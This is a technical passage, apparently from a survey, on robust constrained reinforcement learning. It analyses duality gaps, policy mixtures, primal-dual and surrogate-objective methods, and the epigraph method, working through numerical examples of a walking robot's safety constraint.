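Let $x$ be the probability of trying to leave, so that the controller leaves with probability $m=x(1-p)$ per step. The Bellman equations give

$$V_0=\frac{4}{2+m},\qquad V_1=\frac{2m}{2+m}.$$

For any known $p$, the two values add up to 2, because each step earns exactly one of the two rewards. The trade-off is then a straight line. With $p$ unknown, the objective is worst when attempts usually succeed ($p=0.25$), and the constraint reward is worst when they usually fail ($p=0.75$). The worst-case values are

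$$V_0=\frac{16}{8+3x},\qquad V_1=\frac{2x}{8+x}.$$

Eliminating $x$ gives the best worst-case objective reward for a constraint reward of exactly $v$:

$$V_0=\frac{2-v}{1+v},\qquad 0\le v\le\tfrac29 .$$

| Probability of trying to leave | Worst-case $V_1$ | Worst-case $V_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.000 |
| 0.471 | 0.111 | 1.700 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 1.455 |

This curve is convex, so it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. At a threshold of $1/9$, the best feasible policy tries to leave with probability $8/17$ and earns 1.700, which is the primal value.

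For rewards, the Lagrangian is $V_0+y(V_1-d)$. The policy now maximises it and the price minimises it, so the dual value is at least the primal value. Because the curve is convex, the largest Lagrangian at any price is always at one of the ends. It is $2-y/9$ for the policy that never tries to leave and $16/11+y/9$ for the policy that always does. The two are equal at $y=27/11$, or about 2.45, where both are $19/11\approx 1.727$. This is the dual value, and the gap is 0.027. (Subtracting each reward from 1 turns the rewards into costs, with a primal value of 0.300 and a dual value of 0.273.)

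No value of the multiplier $y$ makes the best feasible policy maximise the Lagrangian. At $y=27/11$, that policy's Lagrangian is within 0.0001 of the lowest of any policy. When $y$ is lower, exact maximisation selects the policy that never leaves, which violates the constraint. When $y$ is higher, it selects the policy that always tries to leave, which is feasible but loses 0.245 of the objective reward.

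Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap, 21/22, for the same discount factor and range of $p$. But they set the threshold to 1, which no policy in this problem can meet because $V_1$ never exceeds $2/9$. Their general formulas are correct for feasible thresholds and give 1.700 and 1.727 at a threshold of $1/9$, a gap of 0.027. The example therefore still supports the theorem that strong duality can fail, though with a much smaller gap than reported.

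### Choosing between policies by a coin toss

A controller can earn more than 1.700 if it may toss a fair coin at the start of each episode to decide whether it will never try to leave or always try to leave during that episode. Its worst-case constraint reward is $\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times\tfrac29=\tfrac19$, which meets the threshold. Its worst-case objective reward is $\tfrac12(2+\tfrac{16}{11})\approx1.727$, which equals the dual value.

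If $p$ were known, some policy without the coin would match these results. Here $p$ is unknown, and the matching policy depends on it. A policy must try to leave with probability 0.421 to match the coin toss's objective reward at $p=0.25$, but with probability 0.471 to match its constraint reward at $p=0.75$. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities does not match the coin toss either. The averaged policy tries to leave half the time, which is feasible but earns only 1.684.

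Letting the controller draw a policy at random for each episode generally makes the problem convex again, because a mixture's rewards are weighted averages of its members' rewards. This holds even if nature has to pick one model before the draw. Zhang and coauthors presumably obtained strong duality in 2024 by using a mixed policy class. Ma and colleagues report that Zhang and coauthors' proof uses a nonstandard policy space, and Kitamura and colleagues list the method among those that average policies.

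The mixture has a drawback for safety because, in the example, the controller violates the constraint in half of the episodes, and the coin flip determines which ones. Suppose two of the robot's gaits have worst-case constraint costs of 0.7 and 1.5. Choosing between them with a fair coin brings the average to 1.1, exactly the threshold, but the expected cost of every run with the second gait can exceed the threshold by up to 0.4. Domain randomisation has the same weakness when it averages over floors.

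The infeasible policy is also where the gain comes from. If every policy in the mixture were feasible, at least one of them would do as well as the average on its own. (This assumes that nature responds to each policy separately. If nature has to commit to one model first, mixing can also help by hedging between models.)

A mixture seems acceptable when the threshold limits something that accumulates over many runs and does no lasting harm in any single run, such as motor wear, energy use or the number of minor stumbles across a fleet. It seems unacceptable when a single run can injure somebody, or when the robot is switched on once and left to work for months, because the policy is then drawn only once. An ordinary policy also limits only the expected cost, so some runs will be worse than others, but the engineer does not start any run knowing that its expected cost may exceed the limit.

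### When the gradients cancel

A suitable multiplier is not enough if the policy update can't find the minimum of the Lagrangian. Kitamura and colleagues prove that policy gradient methods can get stuck even when the uncertainty set contains only two models. For every positive discount factor, they construct a problem in which the Lagrangian has a strict local minimum at least $3\gamma H/16$ above its global minimum. At $\gamma=0.99$ that gap is 18.6, in a problem where each discounted cost is at most $H=100$. With a suitable constraint threshold, this local minimum occurs at the multiplier that solves the dual problem.

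The construction starts from a policy that always takes the second of two actions. Shifting some probability to the first action lowers the objective cost under the objective's worst model, but raises the constraint cost under the constraint's worst model. With a Lagrange multiplier of 1, the two effects cancel in every state, so gradient descent leaves the policy unchanged, even though switching completely to the first action would lower the Lagrangian. A small change to the problem turns this flat point into a strict local minimum.

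This failure cannot happen with a single model and an initial distribution that covers every state. The weighted costs then form one cost function with one Q-function, and if a policy is not optimal, some action in some state improves it.

The two-state counterexample has a similar problem, and its uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. For any multiplier between about 2.01 and 3, both ends of the curve, never leaving and always trying to leave, are local maxima of the Lagrangian. At a multiplier of 2.6, always trying to leave gives the higher value (1.743 against 1.711), but gradient ascent from any initial probability of trying to leave below 0.31 moves towards never leaving. If the multiplier changes slowly, it has to rise to 3 before the policy moves away from never leaving, then fall to about 2.01 before the policy moves back. Training therefore alternates between long periods of violation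 and long periods of excessive caution, and the final policy depends on when training stops.

Kitamura and colleagues also tested a Lagrangian method on small, randomly generated problems with five constraints, using 10 random seeds. With KL sets, the method found no feasible policy. With a set of five separate models, averaging the action probabilities of all the policies up to that point failed. With a single model, averaging the occupancy measures came close to the optimum but averaging the action probabilities did not, as expected from the coin-toss example. Their alternative, the epigraph method, found feasible policies with low cost in all three settings. An erratum has since withdrawn the epigraph method's optimality guarantee, but it does not concern the theorem about cancelling gradients.

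### Why a gap does not settle the matter

Ma and colleagues note that a primal-dual algorithm may still converge to the right policy despite a duality gap. The gap is a property of the ordinary Lagrangian, and an algorithm can use a different Lagrangian.

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty for departing from the threshold. In the two-state example, the policy maximises the Lagrangian, so one can subtract $5\,(V_1-\tfrac19)^2$. This term is zero at the threshold and makes the Lagrangian a concave function of $v$. With a multiplier of 2.43, the maximum is exactly at the best feasible policy, where the Lagrangian is 1.700, compared with 1.668 and 1.663 at the two ends. Gradient ascent with this multiplier reaches this policy from any starting point between the ends, without randomising between policies.

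The penalty works here because its curvature, 10, is greater than the trade-off's largest curvature, 6. In a larger problem, nobody knows the required weight in advance, and a heavy penalty can make the updates unstable. The penalty also doesn't remove every local optimum, and deciding feasibility with many constraints remains NP-hard with augmented methods. Still, an engineer whose primal-dual method oscillates has good reason to try a quadratic term before giving up on multipliers.

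### The methods and their guarantees

Russel and colleagues, who formulated the robust constrained problem in 2020, used a standard policy gradient but replaced the nominal value function with the robust one. Ma and colleagues report that Wang, Miao and Zou criticized this approach in 2022 for ignoring how the worst-case model depends on the policy. The resulting updates are not true gradients of the robust value, so they have no convergence guarantee.

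An algorithm can compute a correct gradient direction if it can compute the worst model. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* derives this direction from a version of Danskin's theorem, a standard result about the derivative of a maximum. The algorithm holds the current worst model fixed and applies the ordinary policy gradient formula, taking both the state frequencies and the Q-values from that model. Combining robust Q-values with state frequencies from the simulator generally gives a different direction. The Lagrangian needs two such gradients, one for the objective cost and one for the constraint cost, each computed under that cost's own worst model. The constraint gradient is scaled by the Lagrange multiplier before the two are added. An algorithm that follows this sum correctly can still fall into the traps described above.

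Wang, Miao and Zou proposed a robust primal-dual method for contamination sets, which uses robust temporal-difference learning to estimate the worst-case values. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, describe its guarantee as local convergence at a rate of $1/T^{1/4}$, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many iterations. Ma and colleagues criticise the method for assuming strong duality. Local convergence still improves on a heuristic, since it at least ensures that the updates approach a point where the gradient vanishes.

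Bossens and Nitanda aim for a global guarantee. In each round, their algorithm performs three updates:

1. It improves the policy by natural policy gradient steps on the combined cost under the current model, with a penalty for moving far from the previous round's policy.
2. It changes the transition model to raise the Lagrangian for the new policy, while staying inside the uncertainty set.
3. It estimates the violation $g=J_1-b$ under the new model and replaces the price $y$ with $\max\{-\eta g,\;y+\eta g\}$.

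The policy update weights the constraint by $y+\eta g$ instead of the multiplier $y$ alone, so it reacts immediately to the latest violation $g$, much as it would with a quadratic penalty. The maximum in the third step keeps this weight from becoming negative. For example, if $\eta=1$, $y=0.1$ and $g=-0.3$, the new $y$ is 0.3 and the weight is 0.

With sampled costs, the error shrinks as $1/T^{1/3}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the number of simulator queries. Reaching an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries each, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many queries. Bossens and Nitanda also derive faster rates for exact gradients in their August 2025 draft, but their ICML 2026 abstract includes only the sample-based rate.

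The theorem assumes that the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular, that each state has a positive probability of being the starting state in training, and that for each model in the set, some policy satisfies the constraints with slack. The analysis also assumes that the algorithm can compute its model updates exactly, because the theory of learning them from samples is not yet well developed.

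The most restrictive assumption is the size of the set. The sum of the absolute changes in the next-state probabilities may be at most of order

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^4}{2\gamma^2\,n\ln A}$$

for $n$ constraints and $A$ actions. With $\gamma=0.99$, one constraint and ten actions, this is about $2\times 10^{-9}$, up to a constant that the theorem does not specify. The slippery floor from the opening example requires a set that allows a change of 0.006. For a long horizon, the proof therefore covers little more than the simulator itself.

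The guarantee also applies to averages over the rounds, not to any single policy. In the two-state counterexample, a method that exactly maximises the ordinary Lagrangian for each multiplier value would eventually alternate between the two extreme policies. Its average constraint reward would approach the threshold and its average objective reward would approach 1.727, although every second policy violates the constraint. An average guarantee can thus hold despite the duality gap. To use it directly, the engineer has to store all the policies and draw one at random for each run, which has the same safety problems as any other mixture of policies.

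Bossens and Nitanda use one transition model for both costs, which can also hide a violation, as in the earlier example of the heavy load and the slippery floor. With the costs in that example, the Lagrangian is larger on the slippery floor than with the heavy load only if the multiplier exceeds 20. Below that, the model update selects the heavy load, so the multiplier falls and the algorithm never detects the violation.

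In their experiments, Bossens and Nitanda replaced the tables with neural networks. Large changes in the multiplier could make the opponent's objective jump, and they restarted part of the optimisation after large model updates to prevent premature convergence. The method scored significantly higher than robust versions of established algorithms on return minus a penalty for constraint violations, both on average and in the worst case over the tested dynamics. This supports the method as a practical optimiser, but a higher combined score doesn't establish that the policies met the constraint.

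An engineer who uses a primal-dual method can avoid some of these problems by saving policies throughout training and computing a separate worst case for each cost. The best feasible saved policy is then safer than the last policy or a random one, but it may still be far from the optimum. In the two-state example, exact maximisation produces two policies, and the only feasible one earns 1.455 instead of 1.700. Ganguly and colleagues therefore drop the multiplier and minimise the larger of the scaled objective cost and the violation.

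## Combining reward and constraints in one surrogate objective

Ganguly and colleagues replace the constrained problem with a problem that has no constraint:

$$\min_\pi\Phi(\pi),\qquad \Phi(\pi)=\max\Big\{\frac{J_0(\pi)}{\lambda},\;J_1(\pi)-b\Big\}.$$

Here $J_0$ and $J_1$ are again worst-case costs, each under its own worst model, and the engineer fixes the scale $\lambda>0$ before training. If a policy violates the constraint by more than $J_0/\lambda$, lowering $\Phi$ requires reducing the constraint cost; otherwise, it requires reducing the objective cost. With several constraints, the second term is the largest violation. The maximum prevents a low objective cost from offsetting a large violation, which a Lagrangian allows because it adds the two costs.

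### What an exact minimiser guarantees

Let $\pi^*$ be the best feasible policy and $\hat\pi$ a minimiser of $\Phi$. Since $\pi^*$ is feasible, its second term is at most zero, while its first term is at least zero because costs are not negative. Therefore $\Phi(\pi^*)=J_0(\pi^*)/\lambda$. Both terms of $\hat\pi$ are at most $\Phi(\hat\pi)$, which is at most $\Phi(\pi^*)$, and so

$$J_0(\hat\pi)\le J_0(\pi^*),\qquad J_1(\hat\pi)-b\;\le\;\frac{J_0(\pi^*)}{\lambda}\;\le\;\frac{H}{\lambda}.$$

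An exact minimiser thus has a cost no higher than that of the constrained optimum and violates the constraint by at most $H/\lambda$. Ganguly and colleagues choose $\lambda=2H/\varepsilon$ to limit the violation to $\varepsilon$, but by this argument $\lambda=H/\varepsilon$ is enough.

The proof uses neither convexity nor occupancy measures, so it holds even when there is a duality gap. In the two-state counterexample to strong duality, a higher probability of trying to leave raises $J_0$ and lowers $J_1$, so $\Phi$ has a single minimum, where its two terms are equal. With $\lambda=100$, the minimiser tries to leave with probability 0.457, compared with 0.471 for the best feasible policy. The minimiser's objective cost is 0.293 instead of 0.300, and it violates the constraint by 0.003.

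The lower cost comes from violating the constraint. When the constraint is active, the two terms are usually equal at the minimum, so the violation should be about $J_0/\lambda$, not zero.

### Choosing the scale

Suppose that the threshold is 20 and that there are only three policies:

| Policy | $J_0$ | $J_1$ | $\Phi$ at $\lambda=5$ | $\Phi$ at $\lambda=10$ | $\Phi$ at $\lambda=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
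| A | 30 | 26 | **6** | 6 | 6 |
| B | 50 | 19 | 10 | 5 | **0.25** |
| C | 45 | 20.5 | 9 | **4.5** | 0.5 |

Only B is feasible. The surrogate selects A, which violates the constraint by 6, when $\lambda<7.5$. It selects C, which violates the constraint by 0.5, when $7.5<\lambda<100$, and B when $\lambda>100$. In general, a policy with violation $v$ can be selected only if $v\le J_0(\pi^*)/\lambda$. For C, this means $\lambda$ can be at most $50/0.5=100$.

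The smallest violation in this list is 0.5, so a large enough $\lambda$ excludes every infeasible policy. Policies that randomise between actions can usually violate the constraint by arbitrarily small amounts, in which case increasing $\lambda$ reduces the violation without eliminating it.

A suitable $\lambda$ depends on the size of the costs. Ganguly and colleagues used $\lambda=50$ in all their tests of this algorithm. At $\gamma=0.99$ this permits a constraint violation of up to 2, which is small compared with their thresholds of 42 and above but larger than the walking robot's threshold of 1.1. For the robot's policy with a worst-case objective cost of 30 and a worst-case constraint cost of 1.3, the two terms at $\lambda=50$ are 0.6 and 0.2, so training would try to increase the robot's speed even though it already stumbles too often. If the best feasible policy has an objective cost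 of 30, limiting the violation to 0.01 requires $\lambda=3{,}000$.

Subtracting a number $L$ from $J_0$ can reduce the $\lambda$ that is needed. The proof requires only that $J_0(\pi^*)$ is not negative, so it also holds for $J_0-L$ with any $L$ up to $J_0(\pi^*)$. The violation is then at most $(J_0(\pi^*)-L)/\lambda$. An engineer can find such an $L$ by training once without the constraint. In the example, policy A has the lowest $J_0$, so $L=30$, and the surrogate selects B once $\lambda$ exceeds 40 instead of 100. Setting $L$ to $J_0(\pi^*)$ would eliminate the violation, and the epigraph method of Kitamura and colleagues in effect searches for this number by bisection.

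The surrogate also works when no policy can meet the threshold. If a feasible policy exists, the minimum of $\Phi$ is at most $H/\lambda$. A higher minimum therefore proves that no policy is feasible, and the minimiser then has the smallest possible violation. A Lagrange multiplier would grow without limit in this case.

### The price of a large scale

Dividing $J_0$ by $\lambda$ also divides the differences in objective cost between policies by $\lambda$. Suppose another policy has the same constraint cost as B but an objective cost of 51. The values of $\Phi$ for the two policies differ by 0.1 at $\lambda=10$ and by 0.005 at $\lambda=200$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best objective cost, the algorithm has to minimise $\Phi$ to within $\varepsilon/\lambda$. For the robot with $\lambda=2{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this tolerance is 0.0005.

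A larger $\lambda$ also requires more accurate estimates. $\Phi$ divides errors in $J_0$ by $\lambda$ but does not scale down errors in $J_1$, so the constraint cost has to be correct to about $\varepsilon/\lambda$. Ganguly and colleagues write that an evaluator with accuracy $\varepsilon$ is enough, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples per update. However, their proof requires an accuracy of about $\varepsilon/\lambda$ for the constraint, which takes about $(\lambda/\varepsilon)^2$ samples, so doubling $\lambda$ quadruples the number of samples per update.

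### The robust natural policy gradient

To minimise $\Phi$, Ganguly and colleagues use a robust natural policy gradient. It starts from a policy that chooses every action with equal probability, and each of its $T$ rounds has four steps:

1. Compute the worst-case value and the robust Q-function of the current policy for every cost, under that cost's own worst model.
2. Compare $J_0/\lambda$ with $J_1-b$ and select the larger term. Let $Q$ be the Q-function of the selected cost, divided by $\lambda$ if this is the objective.
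3. In every state, apply the same exponential update as the robust natural actor-critic: multiply $\pi(a|s)$ by $e^{-\alpha Q(s,a)}$, with step size $\alpha$, and normalise.
4. Save the policy together with its value of $\Phi$.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the saved policy with the lowest $\Phi$.

The exponential in step 3 comes from a small optimisation problem. With the worst model held fixed, the derivative of the cost with respect to $\pi(a|s)$ is $H\,d(s)\,Q(s,a)$, where $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$. A natural policy gradient step lowers the cost along this derivative but adds a penalty for changing the policy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, multiply the penalty in each state by the same factor $H\,d(s)$. The factor then cancels, and each state has its own problem:

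$$\min_{\pi_s}\;\sum_a\pi_s(a)\,Q(s,a)+\frac1\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi_{t,s}).$$

The exponential formula is its solution. The update doesn't require state frequencies, so it is no slower in states the robot rarely visits.

Suppose the robot's current policy has a worst-case cost of 25 for the objective and 1.15 for the constraint, with $\lambda=2{,}000$ and $\alpha=1$. The objective term is then 0.0125 and the constraint term is 0.05, so the algorithm updates the policy to reduce the constraint cost. In one state, the policy chooses with equal probability between a quick step, with a constraint Q-value of 1.5, and a careful step, with a constraint Q-value of 1.0. The update raises the probability of the careful step to 0.62. If such changes lower $J_1$ below about 1.11, the objective term becomes the larger one, and the algorithm switches to it. If the quick step is better by 5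 in the objective's Q-value, the difference after division by $\lambda$ is 0.0025, so undoing the one constraint update takes 200 objective updates. With a large $\lambda$, training corrects violations quickly but improves the objective slowly.

The algorithm must return the best saved policy because $\Phi$ can rise when the selected cost changes, so the last policy may not be the best. Returning the best one also gives a stronger guarantee than the primal-dual methods had. The proof bounds the average of $\Phi$ over all rounds, and the lowest value is at most the average, so a single policy satisfies the bounds on both costs without drawing policies at random. If the values are noisy, the lowest of thousands of estimates is probably too low, so the engineer should evaluate the chosen policy again with fresh samples. Another sensible choice is the saved policy with the lowest objective cost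 among those whose computed $J_1$ is at most $b$. Its objective cost is no higher than that of the policy with the lowest $\Phi$ whenever the latter is feasible.

For small problems, Ganguly and colleagues compute worst cases for KL sets using one fixed temperature. This avoids a search for temperatures, but it penalises the KL divergence rather than limiting it. As printed, the temperature is the same parameter that the text introduces as the radius, with values between 0.02 and 0.1 in the tests. The evaluation can therefore be far more pessimistic than it would be with a radius of that value. For example, if a simulated robot stumbles with probability 0.01, and future costs are 1 when it is upright and 2 when it stumbles, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of stumbling to 0.996. This corresponds to a radius of about 4.6 rather than 0.1.

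The version for large state spaces is an actor-critic with the IPM penalty. As printed, it updates only the critic of the selected cost. While the objective is selected, the policy changes but the estimate of $J_1$ does not, so the policy could become unsafe without the algorithm ever switching to the constraint. Updating both critics in every round avoids this. The actor also uses the selected Q-function without dividing it by $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ affects only the selection. Omitting the division speeds up progress on the objective, but the convergence proof does not cover it.

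### A margin for feasibility

To remove the remaining violation, Ganguly and colleagues tighten the threshold by a margin $\xi$ during training:

$$\Phi_\xi(\pi)=\max\Big\{\frac{J_0(\pi)}{\lambda},\;J_1(\pi)-b+\xi\Big\}.$$

They assume that the best feasible policy itself has a slack of at least $\xi$, so that $J_1(\pi^*)\le b-\xi$. Then $\Phi_\xi(\pi^*)$ is still $J_0(\pi^*)/\lambda$. Let $\lambda=2H/\xi$ and suppose that training ends within $\varepsilon/\lambda$ of the minimum. The first term shows that $J_0(\hat\pi)\le J_0(\pi^*)+\varepsilon$, and the second that

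$$J_1(\hat\pi)-b+\xi\;\le\;\frac{J_0(\pi^*)+\varepsilon}{\lambda}\;\le\;\frac{(H+\varepsilon)\,\xi}{2H}\;\le\;\xi$$

for any $\varepsilon$ up to $H$. The returned policy is therefore feasible. (If $\xi$ is greater than 1, their theorem uses $\lambda=2H$.)

In the example with three policies, B has a slack of 1. With $\xi=1$, the second term of C rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the surrogate selects B once $\lambda$ exceeds about 33 instead of 100. A margin can also be too large. If we add a policy D with costs of 80 and 17 and set $\xi=2$ and $\lambda=200$, the second term of B becomes 1, while $\Phi_\xi$ is 0.4 for D. The surrogate then selects D, whose objective cost is 30 units higher than B's, to gain slack that the constraint does not require.

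### How many updates the theorems require

Ganguly and colleagues prove that if the margin $\xi$ is known, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates are enough to find a feasible policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best objective cost. If $\xi$ is unknown, they set $\xi=0$ and $\lambda=2H/\varepsilon$. The policy then violates the constraint by at most $\varepsilon$, but the number of updates rises to order $1/\varepsilon^4$, because $\Phi$ has to come within $\varepsilon^2/(2H)$ of its minimum.

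The epigraph method also needs order $1/\varepsilon^4$ updates, and repeats them at every bisection step. The surrogate therefore has a better exponent only when the margin is known. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) notes that concurrent work by Ma and colleagues reached the same sample complexity with a method that switches between the costs.

The proof explains both exponents. Under assumptions that involve a number $\beta<1$, it bounds the gap between $\Phi(\pi_t)$ and the minimum by

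$$\frac{1}{1-\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi_t(a|s)-\hat\pi(a|s)\big)\,Q_t(s,a)\Big],$$

where the distribution of $s$ stays the same in every round. For exponential updates, the average of the expectation over $T$ rounds is at most $\alpha H^2/2+\ln A/(\alpha T)$, with $A$ the number of actions. This holds for any sequence of Q-functions with values between 0 and $H$, so it doesn't matter that the algorithm keeps changing the cost it works on. With the best step size, the bound is $H\sqrt{2\ln A/T}$. Bringing $\Phi$ within $\varepsilon/\lambda$ of its minimum, with $\lambda=2H/\xi$, then takes

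$$T=\frac{8H^4\ln A}{(1-\beta)^2\,\xi^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

updates. The theorem as printed has $H^2$ in place of $H^4$, but the proof of Ganguly and colleagues also leads to the fourth power. So does their theorem for an unknown margin, which should agree with this formula when $\xi=\varepsilon$. (Their step size adds a factor equal to the number of states, which the best step size avoids.)

For the walking robot with ten actions, $H=100$, $\xi=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the formula gives about $2\times10^{15}$ updates, even with the smallest possible $\beta$. That many updates are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. Ganguly and colleagues ran 1,000 updates in their tests on small problems. With so few updates, the theorem doesn't guarantee how close a policy is to the optimum. An accurate evaluator can still determine whether a saved policy is feasible, however it was produced.

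Wang, Xu and colleagues prove a faster rate for a single robust cost without constraints, needing only order $1/\varepsilon$ updates. They prove this by comparing each policy with the next one, which fails here if the two policies have different selected costs. Ganguly and colleagues leave open whether the constrained problem allows the faster rate.

### When the best policy has slack

The guarantee for a known margin assumes that the best feasible policy stays strictly below the constraint threshold. But if a robot could walk faster by stumbling slightly more often, and the threshold still permitted that, its policy would not be the best one. Such slack therefore seems possible only if the constraint doesn't lower the best achievable reward.

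This is nearly always correct. Constraint costs change continuously with the policy, so if the best feasible policy has slack, all policies close enough to it are feasible too. It then has the lowest objective cost in its neighbourhood, which makes it a local minimum of $J_0$ even without the constraint. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2022) proves a property called gradient dominance, which implies that such a local minimum is a global one, assuming that the uncertainty set is compact and that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Under these assumptions, the constraint does not change the optimal objective cost.

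*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* gives counterexamples to properties of this kind, so it is worth having an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. For (s,a)-rectangular sets there is a short one. Let $V$ be the robust value function of the best feasible policy $\pi^*$ for the objective, and suppose that some policy without the constraint does better. Then $V$ does not solve the optimality equation, so in at least one state another choice of action has a lower robust Q-value. Let $\pi'$ choose the action with the lowest Q-value in every state, and let a mixed policy follow $\pi'$ with a small probability $\kappa$ at each step and $\pi^*$ otherwise. The robust Bellman operator of the mixed policy turns $V$ into

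$$(1-\kappa)\,V+\kappa\,T^{\pi'}V,$$

which is nowhere higher than $V$ and strictly lower in at least one state. Further updates can only lower it, so the mixed policy has a lower objective cost from that state and a higher one from none. If $\kappa$ is small enough, the slack also keeps it feasible. This contradicts the choice of $\pi^*$.

The three-policy example is consistent with this. B has slack while A has a lower cost only because the list contains no policies between them. The argument can also fail if some states are never starting states. An improvement may then require changing the route to a state and the behaviour in that state together, and no small change does both. Ganguly and colleagues test small problems with random starting distributions that cover every state, so the argument applies to those problems.

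Where it applies, the assumption excludes the problems that call for a constrained method. If the best feasible policy satisfies the constraint with slack, ordinary robust training on the objective already finds the optimal objective value, and the constraint can only help to choose among policies that achieve it.

A weaker guarantee holds if we assume only that some policy has a slack of $\xi$. Let $\pi_\xi$ be the policy with the lowest $J_0$ among those with this slack. The calculation for the margin works with $\pi_\xi$ in place of $\pi^*$, so the returned policy is still feasible, and its $J_0$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $J_0(\pi_\xi)$. The engineer loses the difference between the optimum at the threshold $b$ and the optimum at $b-\xi$. In the two-state counterexample with $\lambda=100$, a margin of 0.01 produces a feasible policy and reduces the objective reward from 1.700 to 1.683.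 Under the conditions of the mixing argument, the difference tends to zero with $\xi$, because small changes can also lower $J_1$ unless it is already at its minimum, but the argument gives no rate. In practice, one can train with a few margins and keep the policy with the lowest $J_0$ among those that pass the evaluation.

### The limit on changes in probability

The number $\beta$ comes from transition dominance, $\gamma\,p(s'|s,a)\le\beta\,p_0(s'|s,a)$, the condition that also restricted double sampling to probability increases of about 1% at $\gamma=0.99$. Adding up both sides over all next states gives $\gamma\le\beta$, so $\beta$ lies between 0.99 and 1. The required number of updates grows steeply as $\beta$ approaches 1, because it is proportional to $1/(1-\beta)^2$:

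| Largest increase in a probability | $\beta$ | Updates, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 0.99495 | about 4 |
| 1% | 0.9999 | 10,000 |

On the slippery floor, the probability of stumbling is 0.013 instead of 0.010, an increase of 30%. The set would include this floor only if $\gamma$ were below 0.77, an effective horizon of about four steps. If the simulator is deterministic, the set can contain only the simulator, as with a KL ball.

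Ganguly and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the simulator has to produce every outcome that can occur in reality, since training cannot sample an outcome the simulator never produces. This requirement is reasonable but much weaker than a limit of 1%. They add that the algorithm doesn't use $\beta$ and that they did not enforce the condition in their tests. The good results in those tests support the algorithm, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

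The condition comes from research on approximate dynamic programming for large robust problems, including *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar, Xu and Mannor, 2013). *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) acknowledges that a similar assumption might look "artificially restrictive", but its convergence result depends on the assumption.

The policy gradient proof uses transition dominance for another purpose, to weight errors by how often each state occurs in the simulator in every round. Each new policy can have a new worst model, which leads the robot to different states. The states where a poor action matters therefore change from round to round, and corrections in one round may not offset errors in the next. Wang, Xu and colleagues avoid the condition by multiplying the step size by at least $H$ with every update, which is a factor of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.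 After a few updates, the policy almost always takes the best action for the current cost. This suits a single cost, but the surrogate often needs a compromise between two, and such large steps would probably make the policy jump between reckless and overcautious behaviour.

### One best policy for every starting state

The last assumption is that a single policy minimises the surrogate from every starting state. In robust problems with one cost, Grand-Clément calls a policy uniformly optimal if it is optimal for all initial distributions. Such a policy exists when the uncertainty sets are (s,a)-rectangular. With two costs, there is generally no such policy, even if the simulator is perfect.

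Suppose that the robot can start in the yard or in the hall, and that both routes lead to the same door. Crossing the yard adds 5 to the constraint cost, and crossing the hall adds nothing. At the door, the robot either runs, which adds 10 to the constraint cost, or walks, which adds 20 to the objective cost. (All numbers include discounting.) Let $b=10$ and $\lambda=10$, and let $x$ be the probability of running. From the hall, the surrogate is

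$$\max\{2(1-x),\;10x-10\},$$

and its minimum is at $x=1$. From the yard it is

$$\max\{2(1-x),\;10x-5\},$$

with its minimum at $x=7/12$. The policy has one value of $x$ for the door, so it cannot minimise both. The same conflict can arise wherever robots with different past costs reach the same state. Adding the accumulated constraint cost to the state would resolve this example, since the policy could then choose differently for the two routes, but it makes the state space larger.

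The proof needs more than the assumption provides. To replace the worst model with the simulator, it requires the selected cost to be no higher under the minimiser $\hat\pi$ than under the current policy, in every state. A minimiser of the maximum need not have this property. Suppose the current policy is reckless in the yard and extremely careful in the hall. Its behaviour in the yard makes the constraint the selected cost, but from the hall it may well stumble less than $\hat\pi$ does, in which case the inequality fails there.

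Some assumption of this strength may be unavoidable when there are many constraints, because an algorithm that always minimized the largest violation could also decide whether a feasible policy exists, which is NP-hard. Even with a single constraint, the updates can get stuck at a suboptimal policy. This can happen where the two terms are equal and every small change that lowers one raises the other. The updates then alternate between the two costs without lowering $\Phi$, although with several models a distant policy might still be better on both. If runs from several different initial policies end at clearly different values of $\Phi$, the higher values are not global minima, and the engineer should keep the policy from the run with the lowest value.

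## Other ways to enforce the constraint, and how to choose

The engineer has to choose the surrogate's scale $\lambda$ before training. The epigraph method of Kitamura and colleagues instead caps the objective cost and searches for the lowest cap that a feasible policy can meet.

### The epigraph method

For a cap $b_0$, the excess of a policy is

$$\Delta_{b_0}(\pi)=\max\{J_0(\pi)-b_0,\;J_1(\pi)-b\}.$$

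A policy with an excess of zero or less is feasible and costs at most $b_0$. The lowest cap for which such a policy exists is the optimal objective cost, and at that cap every policy with the smallest excess is optimal. Raising the cap never raises the smallest excess, so bisection can find the right value:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to $H$ and set $b_0$ to its midpoint.
2. Train a policy to minimise the excess.
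3. If the excess is still positive, the cap is too low, and $b_0$ becomes the lower end of the interval. Otherwise it becomes the upper end.
4. Repeat until the interval is short enough, then train once more at its upper end and return that policy.

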